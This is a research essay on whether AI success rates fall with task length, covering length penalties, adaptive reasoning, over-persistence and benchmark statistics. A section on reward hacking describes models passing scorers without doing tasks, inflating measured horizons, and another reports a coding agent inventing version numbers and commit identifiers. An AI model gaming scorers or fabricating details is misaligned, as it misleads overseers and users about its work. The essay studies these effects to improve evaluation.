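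The toy model predicts some of this pattern. Because the penalty applies only to correct answers and adjusts for typical length, success should fall by the same fraction on every set, and so by more percentage points on the easier ones. But the 7B model lost 12% of its success on GSM8K and only 4% on AIME. Perhaps the model learned to answer briefly and kept doing so on problems that were easier than most of its training problems, none of which came from GSM8K. Arora and Zanette suggest that the strongest penalty shortened answers too quickly for the model to adapt. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) similarly warns that maintaining a strong penalty after answers have become concise can shorten them too much and reduce accuracy.

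The gap between GSM8K and AIME scores remained above 30 points in both models, but the order of the two easier sets changed. The 1.5B model did about equally well on GSM8K and MATH500 without a penalty, but four points better on MATH500, the harder set, with the strongest penalty. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence of a reversal.

The 1.5B model had a larger reversal before Arora and Zanette trained it. It scored 76.3% on GSM8K and 84.7% on MATH500, a difference too large for chance to explain, and used only 676 tokens per GSM8K problem. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty raised this to 1,283 tokens and its GSM8K score to 85.8%. The original model may have been stopping too early on easy problems, though the training could also have helped in other ways, such as teaching it to format its answers as expected.

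### Experiments in which accuracy held or rose

Milder penalties in the same study did little harm. At α = 0.05, the 7B model used 42% fewer tokens on GSM8K than the original model, and its success rate was 92.7%, compared with 92.6% for the original. On AIME it used 18% fewer tokens, and its success rate was 56.0%, compared with 55.7%. Its success rate on MATH500 fell by one percentage point.

Liu and colleagues cut tokens further and raised accuracy on all five of their mathematics benchmarks. They argue that earlier losses in accuracy came more from the training algorithm than from the length penalty. They normalised rewards across the whole batch of problems and made it easier for training to reinforce rare words, such as "Wait", that start a new line of reasoning. They also dropped problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Without that last step, easy problems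 dominated training, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000.

The next table compares several methods by their changes on MATH and the harder AIME, relative to the original model. It includes LC-R1, another method that rewards concise reasoning, which Liu and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Method and model | Change on MATH, points | Change on AIME, points | Cut in tokens on MATH |
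|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | +2.6 | +4.6 | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | +0.6 | +0.2 | 59% |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B, tighter limit on easy problems | +0.6 | −1.5 | 63% |
| Liu and colleagues, Nemotron 8B | −0.4 | −2.9 | 40% |
| Xiang and colleagues, 1.5B | −1 | +2 | 72% |
| LC-R1, 1.5B | −2.5 | −8.8 | 53% |
| LC-R1, 7B | −3.0 | −5.2 | 62% |

Two of these methods push harder for short solutions on easy problems, so they are the most relevant to the toy example. Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems that the model solved at least about half the time and kept it at 4,000 for the rest. Accuracy on MATH didn't fall, but the model was already averaging 1,634 tokens there, so the lower limit wasn't very tight.

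The penalty that Xiang and colleagues scaled by solve rate had a stronger effect on how the model divided its tokens between easy and hard problems. The original model spent 2.4 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, and the trained model spent 5.35 times as many. Yet success on MATH fell only from 81% to 80%. The gain on AIME is harder to interpret because the test limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so many of its answers were probably cut off, and shorter reasoning would have helped even if it was no better.

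Xiang and colleagues also counted words that indicate checking, such as "verify" and "confirm". The count fell by about two thirds while answers became about half as long. Less checking might matter little when a model almost never makes mistakes, but it could matter more on short tasks that need care. The small change on MATH does not indicate such a problem.

### Experiments in which hard problems lost the most

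In four of the seven rows above, the model lost more on AIME than on MATH. With LC-R1, the 1.5B model lost nearly nine points on AIME and less than three on MATH. Liu and colleagues attribute the Nemotron model's loss to public training data that was too easy for such a capable model. They recovered most of the loss by merging part of the trained model's changes back into the original.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of penalty. They put a target length in each prompt and rewarded the model for hitting it:

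reward = correct − 0.0003 · |target − L|

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The model trained with this reward was about one percentage point less accurate than a version trained without length targets. Most of the difference came from AIME, where the unconstrained model could write very long solutions. A second version, which only had to stay below the target, matched the unconstrained model's accuracy. It could use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones.

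This direction agrees with the toy model's result for a uniform penalty. It would make success fall more steeply with difficulty and so strengthen monotonicity. The penalty's strength, the algorithm and the training data all seem to affect which problems lose the most, but they differ too much between the studies to separate their effects.

MATH and AIME are also a poor pair for detecting a reversal, because their success rates differed by roughly 30 to 60 points in every case. A penalty would have to severely reduce success on MATH before the order could change. A smaller effect could reverse the order of sets with similar success rates, such as GSM8K and MATH500.

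### Short proofs in 2019

Rewards for short solutions caused trouble before reasoning models existed. In *Towards Finding Longer Proofs*, Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues (2019) trained a program to prove arithmetic statements, with a reward biased towards shorter proofs. To prove that (1 + 1) + (2 · 2) = (0 + 2) + 4, the program can calculate both sides and compare the results, which works for any true equation of this kind. Or it can match the parts, since 1 + 1 equals 0 + 2 and 2 · 2 equals 4. Matching gives a shorter proof here but fails when the parts don't correspond.

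The program practised on 810 equations containing only the numbers 0 and 1, then attempted equations with numbers from 2 to 9. One version used a curriculum, first practising the last steps of a known proof and gradually working back to the start. It solved 3% of the new problems, while a version without the curriculum solved 47%. After inspecting the proofs, Zombori and colleagues concluded that the curriculum made the program better at finding short proofs of its training problems, and that it overfitted to them.

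Both versions had the same bias in their reward, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that bias. The failures also came on problems larger than those in training, rather than on short ones. Still, a shortcut fails wherever the pattern it relies on is missing, and that can happen on short problems too. For example, matching parts wouldn't prove 2 + 2 = 1 + 3.

### From difficulty to human time

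Xu and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks, and their results also point towards greater harm on longer tasks. The agents did simulated household chores, and steps in a failed run earned partial credit if they resembled steps in a successful run at the same chore. Xu and colleagues normally used the longest successful run for comparison. Switching to the shortest lowered overall success from 93.7% to 91.7%. Success at finding and placing two objects fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, while success with a single object rose from 96% to 100%. They suggest that the shortest runs steer the agent towards one efficient path and discourage exploration. But each figure averages only three training runs with widely varying results, and the change is not a length penalty.

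None of these studies reports success rates before and after training with a length penalty for tasks grouped by how long they take people, and none applies a length penalty to coding agents. They measure difficulty by the type of problem or by how often the model solves it, and neither is the same as the time a person needs.

The problems also span a narrow range of human completion times. The AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, and grade-school problems usually take less. By METR's measure, even the hardest of these sets consists mostly of short tasks. The losses on GSM8K therefore show that a reward for short solutions can hurt easy problems more than hard ones within that range, but not how it would affect ten-minute tasks compared with four-hour ones.

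## Other training effects that lower success on short tasks or inflate it on long ones

A length penalty in training could make a model put too little work into a short task. Developers also train models to decide, problem by problem, whether to reason at all. A model that judges by how hard a problem looks might rush a short task with a hidden difficulty but work carefully on a long task that looks hard. Training on long tasks could instead make a model keep working on a short task it has already solved. A model that learns to satisfy a benchmark's scorer without doing the task could seem better at long tasks than it is.

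### Models that choose when to reason

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained two small models to start each answer either with a chain of thought or with an empty one, which takes them straight to the written solution. Apart from a baseline that depends only on the problem, the reward is:

reward = correct + δ · skipped

Here "correct" and "skipped" are each 1 or 0, and δ is a bonus for skipping the chain of thought. Training favours skipping when it lowers the success rate by less than δ. In the main experiments δ was 0.05, so the model should learn to skip even when this lowers its success rate on a problem by up to 5 percentage points.

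Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, used a different reward. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct answer with long reasoning earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either kind earns −1. It follows that a short answer has the higher expected reward when

p_short > (1 − γ/2) · p_long

where p_short and p_long are the model's chances of success without and with long reasoning. If γ were 0.2, the model should answer briefly whenever that preserves at least 90% of its success rate.

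Both rules limit the damage on any problem whose difficulty the model can recognise. But the model's first token determines whether it reasons, so it chooses before doing any work and may treat similar-looking problems alike. Suppose it can't tell two kinds of short task apart. In this invented example, it succeeds on 99% of plain tasks with or without reasoning, but on tasks with a catch it succeeds 90% of the time with reasoning and 20% without. If 5% of the tasks have a catch, always skipping reasoning lowers average success by only 3.5 points, so a bonus of 0.05 for skipping teaches the model to skip every time. It then fails 80% of the tasks with a catch. On a benchmark where most short tasks have a catch, it could easily do worse than on long tasks that prompt it to reason.

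This choice has done little harm to success on easy problems in ordinary mathematics. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues skipped reasoning on 99.6% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and failed 9.0% of the set, so its error rate without reasoning was also about 9%. The original model, which always reasoned, failed 12.1%. On the harder MATH500, the trained model skipped reasoning on 76.6% of the problems and failed 8.0% of the full set, so its error rate without reasoning was at most about 10%.

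Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model with several values of the bonus. The table gives its success rate, with the share of problems on which it skipped reasoning in brackets:

| Bonus δ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% (70.4%) | 86.0% (50.0%) | 34.8% (0.2%) |
| 0.05 | 83.1% (86.9%) | 82.0% (76.8%) | 31.0% (40.4%) |
| 0.1 | 82.5% (91.7%) | 78.2% (90.4%) | 26.7% (83.5%) |

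Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.1 lowered scores by 2 points on the easiest set and about 8 on each of the others, whereas a reversal would require a larger drop on the easiest set. With no bonus, the model did slightly better on MATH500 than on GSM8K, but with the largest bonus it did 4 points worse, so the pressure to skip put the two sets in the expected order.

Fang and colleagues trained a model to choose between answering briefly and reasoning at length. It reasoned at length on 13% of GSM8K problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and all AIME problems. Compared with the original model, its success rate rose by less than a percentage point on GSM8K, fell by less than a point on AIME, and fell from 86.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500. Much of the MATH-500 loss came before the model learned to choose, when it was taught both styles of answer by imitation. Versions trained only by imitation scored about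 83% on MATH-500 even when they always reasoned at length.

Misjudging difficulty can lower success, though. Fang and colleagues used a separate language model to select which problems needed long reasoning. AIME problems take only a few lines to state, and this router sent more than half of them to a model that answers briefly. Success on AIME was 16.7%, compared with 28.0% when the reasoning model handled every problem. AIME was the hardest set, so the router's mistakes made success fall more steeply with difficulty.

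Training can also fail to teach a model to choose when to reason at length. Fang and colleagues trained a model with the standard version of GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem. Within about 120 updates, the model stopped reasoning at length, however hard the problem was. GRPO divides each attempt's effect on training by the length of the answer, so if a long answer has 5,000 tokens and a short one 500, the decision to reason gets about a tenth of the weight of the decision not to. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the decision the same weight in both cases. Without the fix, success would probably fall most on the problems that most need reasoning. If those are also the longer tasks, this would again preserve monotonicity.

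### Short questions with a catch

School and competition problem sets contain few tasks that look much easier than they are. Models that answer without reasoning provide better evidence about such tasks. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that always answers in one pass. Jev was right on 99% of items that need fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning, but on only 50% of those that need more than 4,000. Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned first, stayed above 94%. Nearly all of Jev's disadvantage came from one group of items, which required applying policies, dates and rules with several steps. Jev got 73% of that group right, and Qwen3.8-27B got 99%.

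A person could probably work through many such items in minutes, so they would count as short tasks by METR's measure. A model that wrongly skipped reasoning on them could lose a quarter of its successes on them. Jev doesn't choose when to reason, so its results show how much a wrong choice could lower success but don't measure how often a model would make one.

People can answer some trick questions in seconds. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asks seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The test compares how likely each model is to answer "walk" or "drive" immediately after the question, without reasoning first. For six of the seven, "walk" was more likely under all six wordings of the question. When the wording hid or contradicted the distance, every model became more likely to answer "drive", so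 the short distance seems to have made the wrong answer more likely.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives the same explanation for wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. Both wrote out several reasons for walking, so a longer answer doesn't guarantee that a model notices the catch. These questions attract interest because models get them wrong, so they are weak evidence of a model's average success on tasks that take seconds. But they show that a benchmark could contain a group of very short tasks that many models fail.

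Some evidence of the same problem comes from a deployed product. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it was making things up. Boris Cherny of Anthropic read five of their transcripts and reported on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the model had invented a version number, part of a commit identifier and a list of packages, each time in a turn with no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He thought that adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason in each turn, was allocating too little reasoning to some turns. As a temporary fix, he suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget.

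Five transcripts from dissatisfied users can't give an error rate, because they don't show how many turns without reasoning were correct, and most may have been. Users who turned off adaptive thinking disagreed about whether it helped. One said it made a huge difference, while another soon got similarly poor results and concluded that it wasn't the answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three product changes, and adaptive thinking was not among them. But in two of those changes, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort and told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

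The instruction to be brief was part of a prompt change that showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them, so the usual tests can miss the damage from a push for brevity. This was a change in instructions rather than in training, and Anthropic doesn't report whether performance fell more on short or long tasks.

An agent can invent a commit identifier in the middle of a long task as well as in a short one. A long task contains many turns that look easy, and an agent that decides turn by turn whether to reason can skip reasoning on any of them. If each of 50 such turns has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, the agent gets through all of them only about 60% of the time. So for agents, adaptive reasoning could well hurt long tasks more than short ones. It is likely to favour long tasks only where the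 agent decides once, at the start, or where later feedback lets it repair its mistakes.

### Habits learned from long work

A model trained on long jobs may learn to keep going when it should stop. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to work in a computer terminal by imitating about 59,000 completed runs of a stronger model, with no reward for solving tasks. They trained four versions on the same runs, cutting the runs off at a different length for each version (roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens).

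The later parts of a run often show the stronger model dealing with something that has gone wrong. A student that sees only the beginnings gets less practice at diagnosing an error and trying again. Dang and colleagues tested each version eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal work. The table shows successes out of eight on four of the tasks, with the average number of rounds of interaction per run in brackets. The last column gives the total number of successful attempts on all tasks:

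| Version | Web scraper | Vim task | Fortran build | Small maze | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2 (6.9) | 4 (28.3) | 2 (10.5) | 0 | 78 |
| 8K | 8 (7.4) | 5 (13.0) | 3 (15.5) | 0 | 97 |
| 12K | 3 (7.3) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (11.6) | 0 | 111 |
| 16K | 5 (9.3) | 3 (23.1) | 7 (12.9) | 2 (20.6) | 110 |

Longer training runs helped overall, and most where the agent had to recover from errors. In the Fortran task, the build always fails at first, so every success is a recovery, and the 16K version succeeded more than twice as often as the 8K version. On the web scraper and vim tasks, the 16K version did worse and took longer. Dang and colleagues found what they call over-persistence in its failed web scraper runs. It often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then either corrected it over and over or introduced an error that broke the script.

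This account of those runs is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support a general effect. Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes in eight as noise, and the gap on the vim task is two. The gap on the web scraper task is three, but if the 8K and 16K versions were equally good at it, all three failures would still fall on the 16K version about one time in ten. With dozens of tasks to choose from, a few such gaps should appear by chance.

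The 12K version's results are also hard to explain. It did worse than the 16K version on both tasks, although one would expect it to be less over-persistent. It succeeded only three times on the web scraper, but its runs were no longer than the 8K version's, so endless editing probably didn't cause most of its failures.

Over-persistence doesn't seem to have lowered success on the easiest tasks. The 16K version succeeded in all eight attempts at several of them, including correcting file permissions and extracting data safely from an archive. It also fixed a version problem with the Python library pandas every time, but took an average of 17.5 rounds, while another version trained on selected long runs took 9.9.

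Dang and colleagues don't report how long these tasks take people, so their results can't be plotted as a success curve. They also compare versions of a model on the same task, rather than one version on short and long tasks. Reinforcement learning on short tasks might also correct the habit, because a run earns no reward if further editing breaks a working script. The habit seems more likely to survive in a model that gets nearly all of its practice on long tasks, but these experiments didn't test that.

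### Too much reasoning on simple problems

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and *The Illusion of Thinking*, both from 2025, reported that longer reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy on simple problems. In the mathematics experiments of Zhang and colleagues, any such effect was small. Before training their 7B model to choose whether to reason, they compared its answers with and without reasoning on the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Without reasoning, its success rate was about the same on the three easiest levels and slightly higher on the very easiest. But on GSM8K, which is easier than MATH500 overall, the same model scored 87.9% with reasoning and 85.1% without, and the 1.5B model scored 9 points higher with reasoning.

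More often, the extra reasoning wastes time and money but doesn't change the success curve. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models and found that reasoning models often spend hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without doing any better.

The harm may be greater outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studies questions about what other people know or believe, and finds that models fail more often when they deliberate longer. This may be partly because models think longer about questions they find hard. But limiting the number of reasoning tokens also reduced the failures, which suggests that some of the extra deliberation caused mistakes. When a question was ambiguous, models tended to switch between interpretations and to replace right answers with wrong ones.

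Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent reasoning model, shows little sign of the problem on easy items. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Jev's one-pass answers scored within about a point of Qwen's on four of the five sources of questions. If reasoning seriously hurt performance on easy items, Qwen should have fallen clearly behind there. Overlong reasoning could make success lower on short tasks than on long ones only if it cut success on the short tasks by more than their usual advantage. A loss of a point or two could do that only between tasks of nearly equal difficulty.

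### Passing the scorer without doing the task

Cheating, often called reward hacking, affects the success curve differently because it raises the measured success rate without making the model more capable. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scorer accepts, so if a model finds a quick way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task, training reinforces that shortcut along with legitimate solutions. A length penalty would strengthen that reinforcement.

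There is a simple reason to expect more of this on long tasks. A shortcut may take about as much effort on a ten-hour task as on a ten-minute one, while honest work takes far more effort and fails more often. Suppose a model succeeds honestly with probability h, and when it can't, it gets a false pass with probability c. Its measured success rate is then

measured = h + (1 − h) · c

If an attempt that would otherwise fail has a 30% chance of a false pass (c = 0.3), a short task that the model solves honestly 90% of the time scores 93%, and a long task that it solves honestly 20% of the time scores 44%. False passes add 3 percentage points to the short task's score and 24 to the long task's, because the model honestly solves the long task less often.

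If c, the chance that a task the model didn't solve honestly still passes, is the same at every length, it flattens the curve but can't reverse it, because the measured rate still falls whenever the honest rate does. A reversal requires c to rise with length. For example, if honest success falls from 60% to 50% between two lengths while c rises from 0.1 to 0.4, measured success rises from 64% to 70%.

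Even without a reversal, cheating can greatly lengthen the measured horizon. Suppose honest success follows METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling. If c is 0.3, measured success falls to 50% on tasks 2.9 times as long as the honest horizon, where honest success is about 29%. If c is 0.45, the measured horizon is about 14 times the honest one. If c is 0.5 or more, measured success never drops to 50%.

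In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The two higher figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement and longer than any task in its suite, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. They are not evidence that the model can do 71-hour tasks, with or without cheating.

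Undetected cheating can inflate scores. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. Reviewers have more to read in long runs, so they might miss more cheating there, but this is a guess.

Three horizons for one model can't show whether it cheated more often on long tasks, because each combines results from tasks of every length. METR would have to break the cheating down by how long the tasks take humans. Counting the cheating runs as failures would make the curve steeper if most of them occurred on long tasks, and flatter if many occurred on very short ones. For a model near the top of the suite, that flattening could even lengthen the reported horizon.

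## How a benchmark can test the assumption

METR chose its tasks to measure horizons. A search for reversals needs a somewhat different collection of tasks and a different analysis. The table lists six steps, in the order a benchmark developer would take them:

| Step | What to do | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plot raw success by length band within each task family | Monotonicity within one kind of work and, with two models, the ranking claim |
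| 2 | Compare a curve that can't rise with one that can | Monotonicity over the whole set of tasks |
| 3 | Count the independent tasks in each band | Whether the data could reveal a reversal at all |
| 4 | Test models on parts of long tasks and on longer versions of one task | The parts claim, and monotonicity with the kind of task held fixed |
| 5 | Run the tasks before and after efficiency training, at several effort settings | Whether a reversal comes from lost ability or withheld effort |
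| 6 | Audit failures and successes | Whether a reversal is real |

Task-by-task monotonicity needs no further test, because real models already violate it.

### Raw success within each kind of work

A developer should first plot raw success rates separately for each kind of work, so that the mix of tasks can't create or hide a reversal. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) describes one example, tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The telecom tasks average about 60 steps, compared with 25 for the airline and 27 for the shop. Three models scored roughly 34–49% on the telecom tasks and 74–79% on the shop tasks. In a pooled plot, success would fall steeply with length, even if the telecom tasks were harder for reasons unrelated to length.

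METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, an average of fewer than three per family. That is too few to plot each family separately, so an analyst would have to use broader groups such as cybersecurity. A new benchmark could instead include every kind of task at every length.

The bands can't be very narrow because the human times contain errors. Five bands that each cover a fourfold range would reach from 1 minute to about 17 hours. The developer should set the band edges before looking at the results, since moving an edge can make a small reversal appear or disappear.

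### A curve that can't rise against one that can

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never rises. It starts from the raw rates and, wherever a longer band has a higher rate than the band before it, replaces both with their combined average. It repeats this until no rise is left. Suppose each of four bands has 50 independent tasks:

| Band | Raw success | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
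| 4 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 60% |

The middle bands are in the wrong order, with 40 successes on the shorter tasks and 44 on the longer ones, so the fit gives both 84%. The raw rates are the freest possible curve. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better they fit the results:

2 · [ 40 · ln(0.80/0.84) + 10 · ln(0.20/0.16) + 44 · ln(0.88/0.84) + 6 · ln(0.12/0.16) ] ≈ 1.2

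A statistic of 1.2 is weak evidence of a reversal. If the model were equally good at the two middle bands, chance would put their raw rates in the expected order about half of the time, making the two curves identical and the statistic exactly zero. Only the other half of the cases follow the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the probability from a standard chi-square table has to be halved, from 27% to 14%. The threshold for significance at the 5% level also drops, from 3.84 to 2.71, which is still well above 1.2.

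The halving is right only if no other bands could be tied. If the model were equally good at all four bands, the raw rates would fall into the expected order one time in 24, and the threshold would be about 6.2. To avoid working out each case by hand, the analyst can simulate many sets of results from the isotonic fit, calculate the statistic for each and count how many reach 1.2. With these numbers, about one in seven would. If tasks come in families, the simulated results have to be correlated within families too.

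A non-significant result doesn't establish monotonicity. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point rise runs from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise, so the data can't rule out a large reversal. To support the assumption, a developer could decide in advance how large a rise would be harmless, perhaps 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

METR compared the two kinds of curve across all models together, so it could easily have missed a reversal in a single model. But comparing them separately for each of the 26 models, with one test per model at a 5% threshold, could produce one or two false alarms by chance.

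### How many tasks the test needs

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ in two bands, the approximate number of independent tasks needed in each is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 90% against 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 tasks per band. Distinguishing 90% from 70% takes about 60 tasks per band, and distinguishing 90% from 85% takes nearly 700. METR's whole suite has barely enough tasks to fill one band for the 10-point comparison.

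Repeated runs can't make up for missing tasks if runs on the same task mostly agree. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, each task counts as

m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent observations. Eight runs with a correlation of 0.8 count as 8/6.6, or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of runs would count as only 1.25. A correlation this high is realistic. GPT-5's consistent passes and failures on tasks near its horizon imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 there.

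For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to add tasks than to run each task more times. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.8, six runs on each of METR's 228 tasks provide about as much information as 270 independent observations. The same 1,368 runs, split into two runs on each of 684 unrelated tasks, would provide as much as about 760.

Similar tasks cause the same problem. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, a family of 20 tasks provides about as much evidence as three independent tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves with METR's, they allowed for this by treating the 79 families as the units of evidence instead of the runs or tasks.

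### Short tasks cut from long ones

A benchmark can test the parts claim only if it includes short tasks that are parts of its long ones. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 732 pairs of questions in which the steps or knowledge needed for the easy question are a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

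They define a consistency score as the probability of solving the easy question given success on the hard one. If P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the chances of solving the easy and hard questions in pair i, it is:

consistency = Σ P(aᵢ) · P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average among the 19 models they tested, at 92.2%. Its results by domain were:

| Domain | Hard questions | Easy questions | Easy, given success on the hard one |
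|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

All 19 models did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones in every domain. On code, though, GPT-4 Turbo failed the easy question about 12% of the time when it could do the hard one. Average success can therefore fall as difficulty rises even when there are many pairs in which a model can do the hard question but not the easy one.

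Some of these failures may be random slips, since a model that can solve every question would still score below 100% if it made occasional mistakes. Repeated runs can separate a part that the model sometimes gets wrong from one that it never gets right. The models are also old, and the questions would take a person minutes at most, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

Some benchmarks for long agent tasks already have part of the structure needed for this test. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides each of its 46 tasks into subtasks with intermediate checks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105 tasks for agents working in a computer terminal, most with six segments delivered one after another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached and passed all six 47% of the time. For GLM-5.3-Flash,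 the figures were 74% and 16%.

These falling rates don't test monotonicity, because a run that passes six segments must already have passed the first three. A test would start a model at, say, the fourth segment and compare its success there with that of runs that completed the earlier segments themselves. Huang and colleagues already replay the reference solution one segment at a time in a clean environment to check their tasks, and the same replay could create the starting point. If models did worse when started partway through, they might lack something they would have learned from the earlier work. Giving some models notes on the earlier segments would help show whether that was the reason.

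Testing in pairs also takes fewer tasks, because differences in difficulty between unrelated tasks don't add noise. Suppose a model solves 90% of the long tasks and 80% of their parts, and it solves only the long task in 12% of pairs and only the part in 2%. Detecting the difference would then take about 110 pairs, compared with 200 tasks in each band if the tasks were unrelated.

### Longer versions of the same task

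A benchmark can also lengthen one task while keeping each step equally hard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free record less than half of the time by the fifteenth turn. (These models answered without writing out any reasoning.)

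An error-free record can't become more likely as a task gets longer, so this curve had to fall. Step accuracy could have risen, as it often does when people practise, but it fell too. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong answers into the history, later steps became less accurate. Reasoning models didn't show this effect, so their step accuracy might stay flat over long tasks. That would remove one reason to expect their success to fall quickly.

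A second experiment used a binary search, which relies on monotonicity, to find the largest number of additions that a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The result was 2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. A binary search discards half of the remaining range after each result, so if a model fails at 100 additions, the search never tries 150. This saves many runs, but a benchmark designed to detect reversals has to test the whole range.

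In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks in four domains, including web browsing and databases. In some, they inserted steps that even an ideal agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks. In others, they joined several independent tasks into one. Both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded less often as tasks got longer, and their success rates usually fell gradually at first and then sharply. If every part of a joined task must succeed, the success rate will almost inevitably fall as tasks are added, so the inserted steps are the better test.

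Their task sets also overlap, since each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus longer ones. This keeps the levels comparable but can make a reversal look smaller. If a model solved 80% of the first level's tasks and 90% of an equal number of new, longer ones, it would score 85% on the second level, a rise of 5 points instead of 10. Reporting the new tasks separately would avoid this.

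Yang, Song and colleagues' AgentCE-Bench controls length and difficulty separately. The model fills gaps in a timetable or shopping plan. More gaps make the task longer, and it gets harder with more decoys, which look right for one gap but break a rule for the whole plan. Average scores fell as the number of gaps or decoys grew. But each combination of gaps and decoys has only six puzzles, one per domain, so a small reversal in this trend would be hard to see. More gaps also give the model more choices to reconcile, so difficulty may not stay quite constant even when the number of decoys is fixed.

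Extra operations don't always make a task longer for a model. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in order because each depends on the previous one's output. They estimated depth by telling models their turn limit and finding the smallest limit at which a model succeeded. Their main test model could solve 296 tasks from four computer-generated datasets, and 94% of those tasks needed at most three turns. In two benchmarks built or reviewed by people, tasks with a lot of work or a lot of depth, but not both, were no harder than tasks with little of either. Lengthening a task with operations that fit into one script could therefore produce a flat success curve that gives little evidence about longer chains of decisions.

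A developer should measure a task's length by timing people on it rather than by counting the model's turns, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Each version should be timed separately, because someone who has done a step ten times will probably do the next ten faster.

### Lost ability or withheld effort

If a model does badly on short tasks after training that rewards efficiency, it may have lost the ability to do them, or it may be stopping too soon. Running the same tasks on the model before and after that training, at more than one effort setting, can separate these explanations. In this invented example, training lowers success on short tasks but not on long ones:

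| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, default effort | 92% | 70% |
| Before training, high effort | 93% | 72% |
| After training, default effort | 68% | 70% |
| After training, high effort, if the model had been stopping too soon | 92% | 72% |
| After training, high effort, if it had lost the ability | 69% | 72% |

At the default effort setting, efficiency training lowers the model's score on short tasks by 24 points and leaves its score on long tasks unchanged, so it now scores higher on long tasks than on short ones. A high effort setting restores the short-task score only if the model can still do those tasks. The original model also needs to be tested at the high setting, because extra effort might improve any model's score on short tasks.

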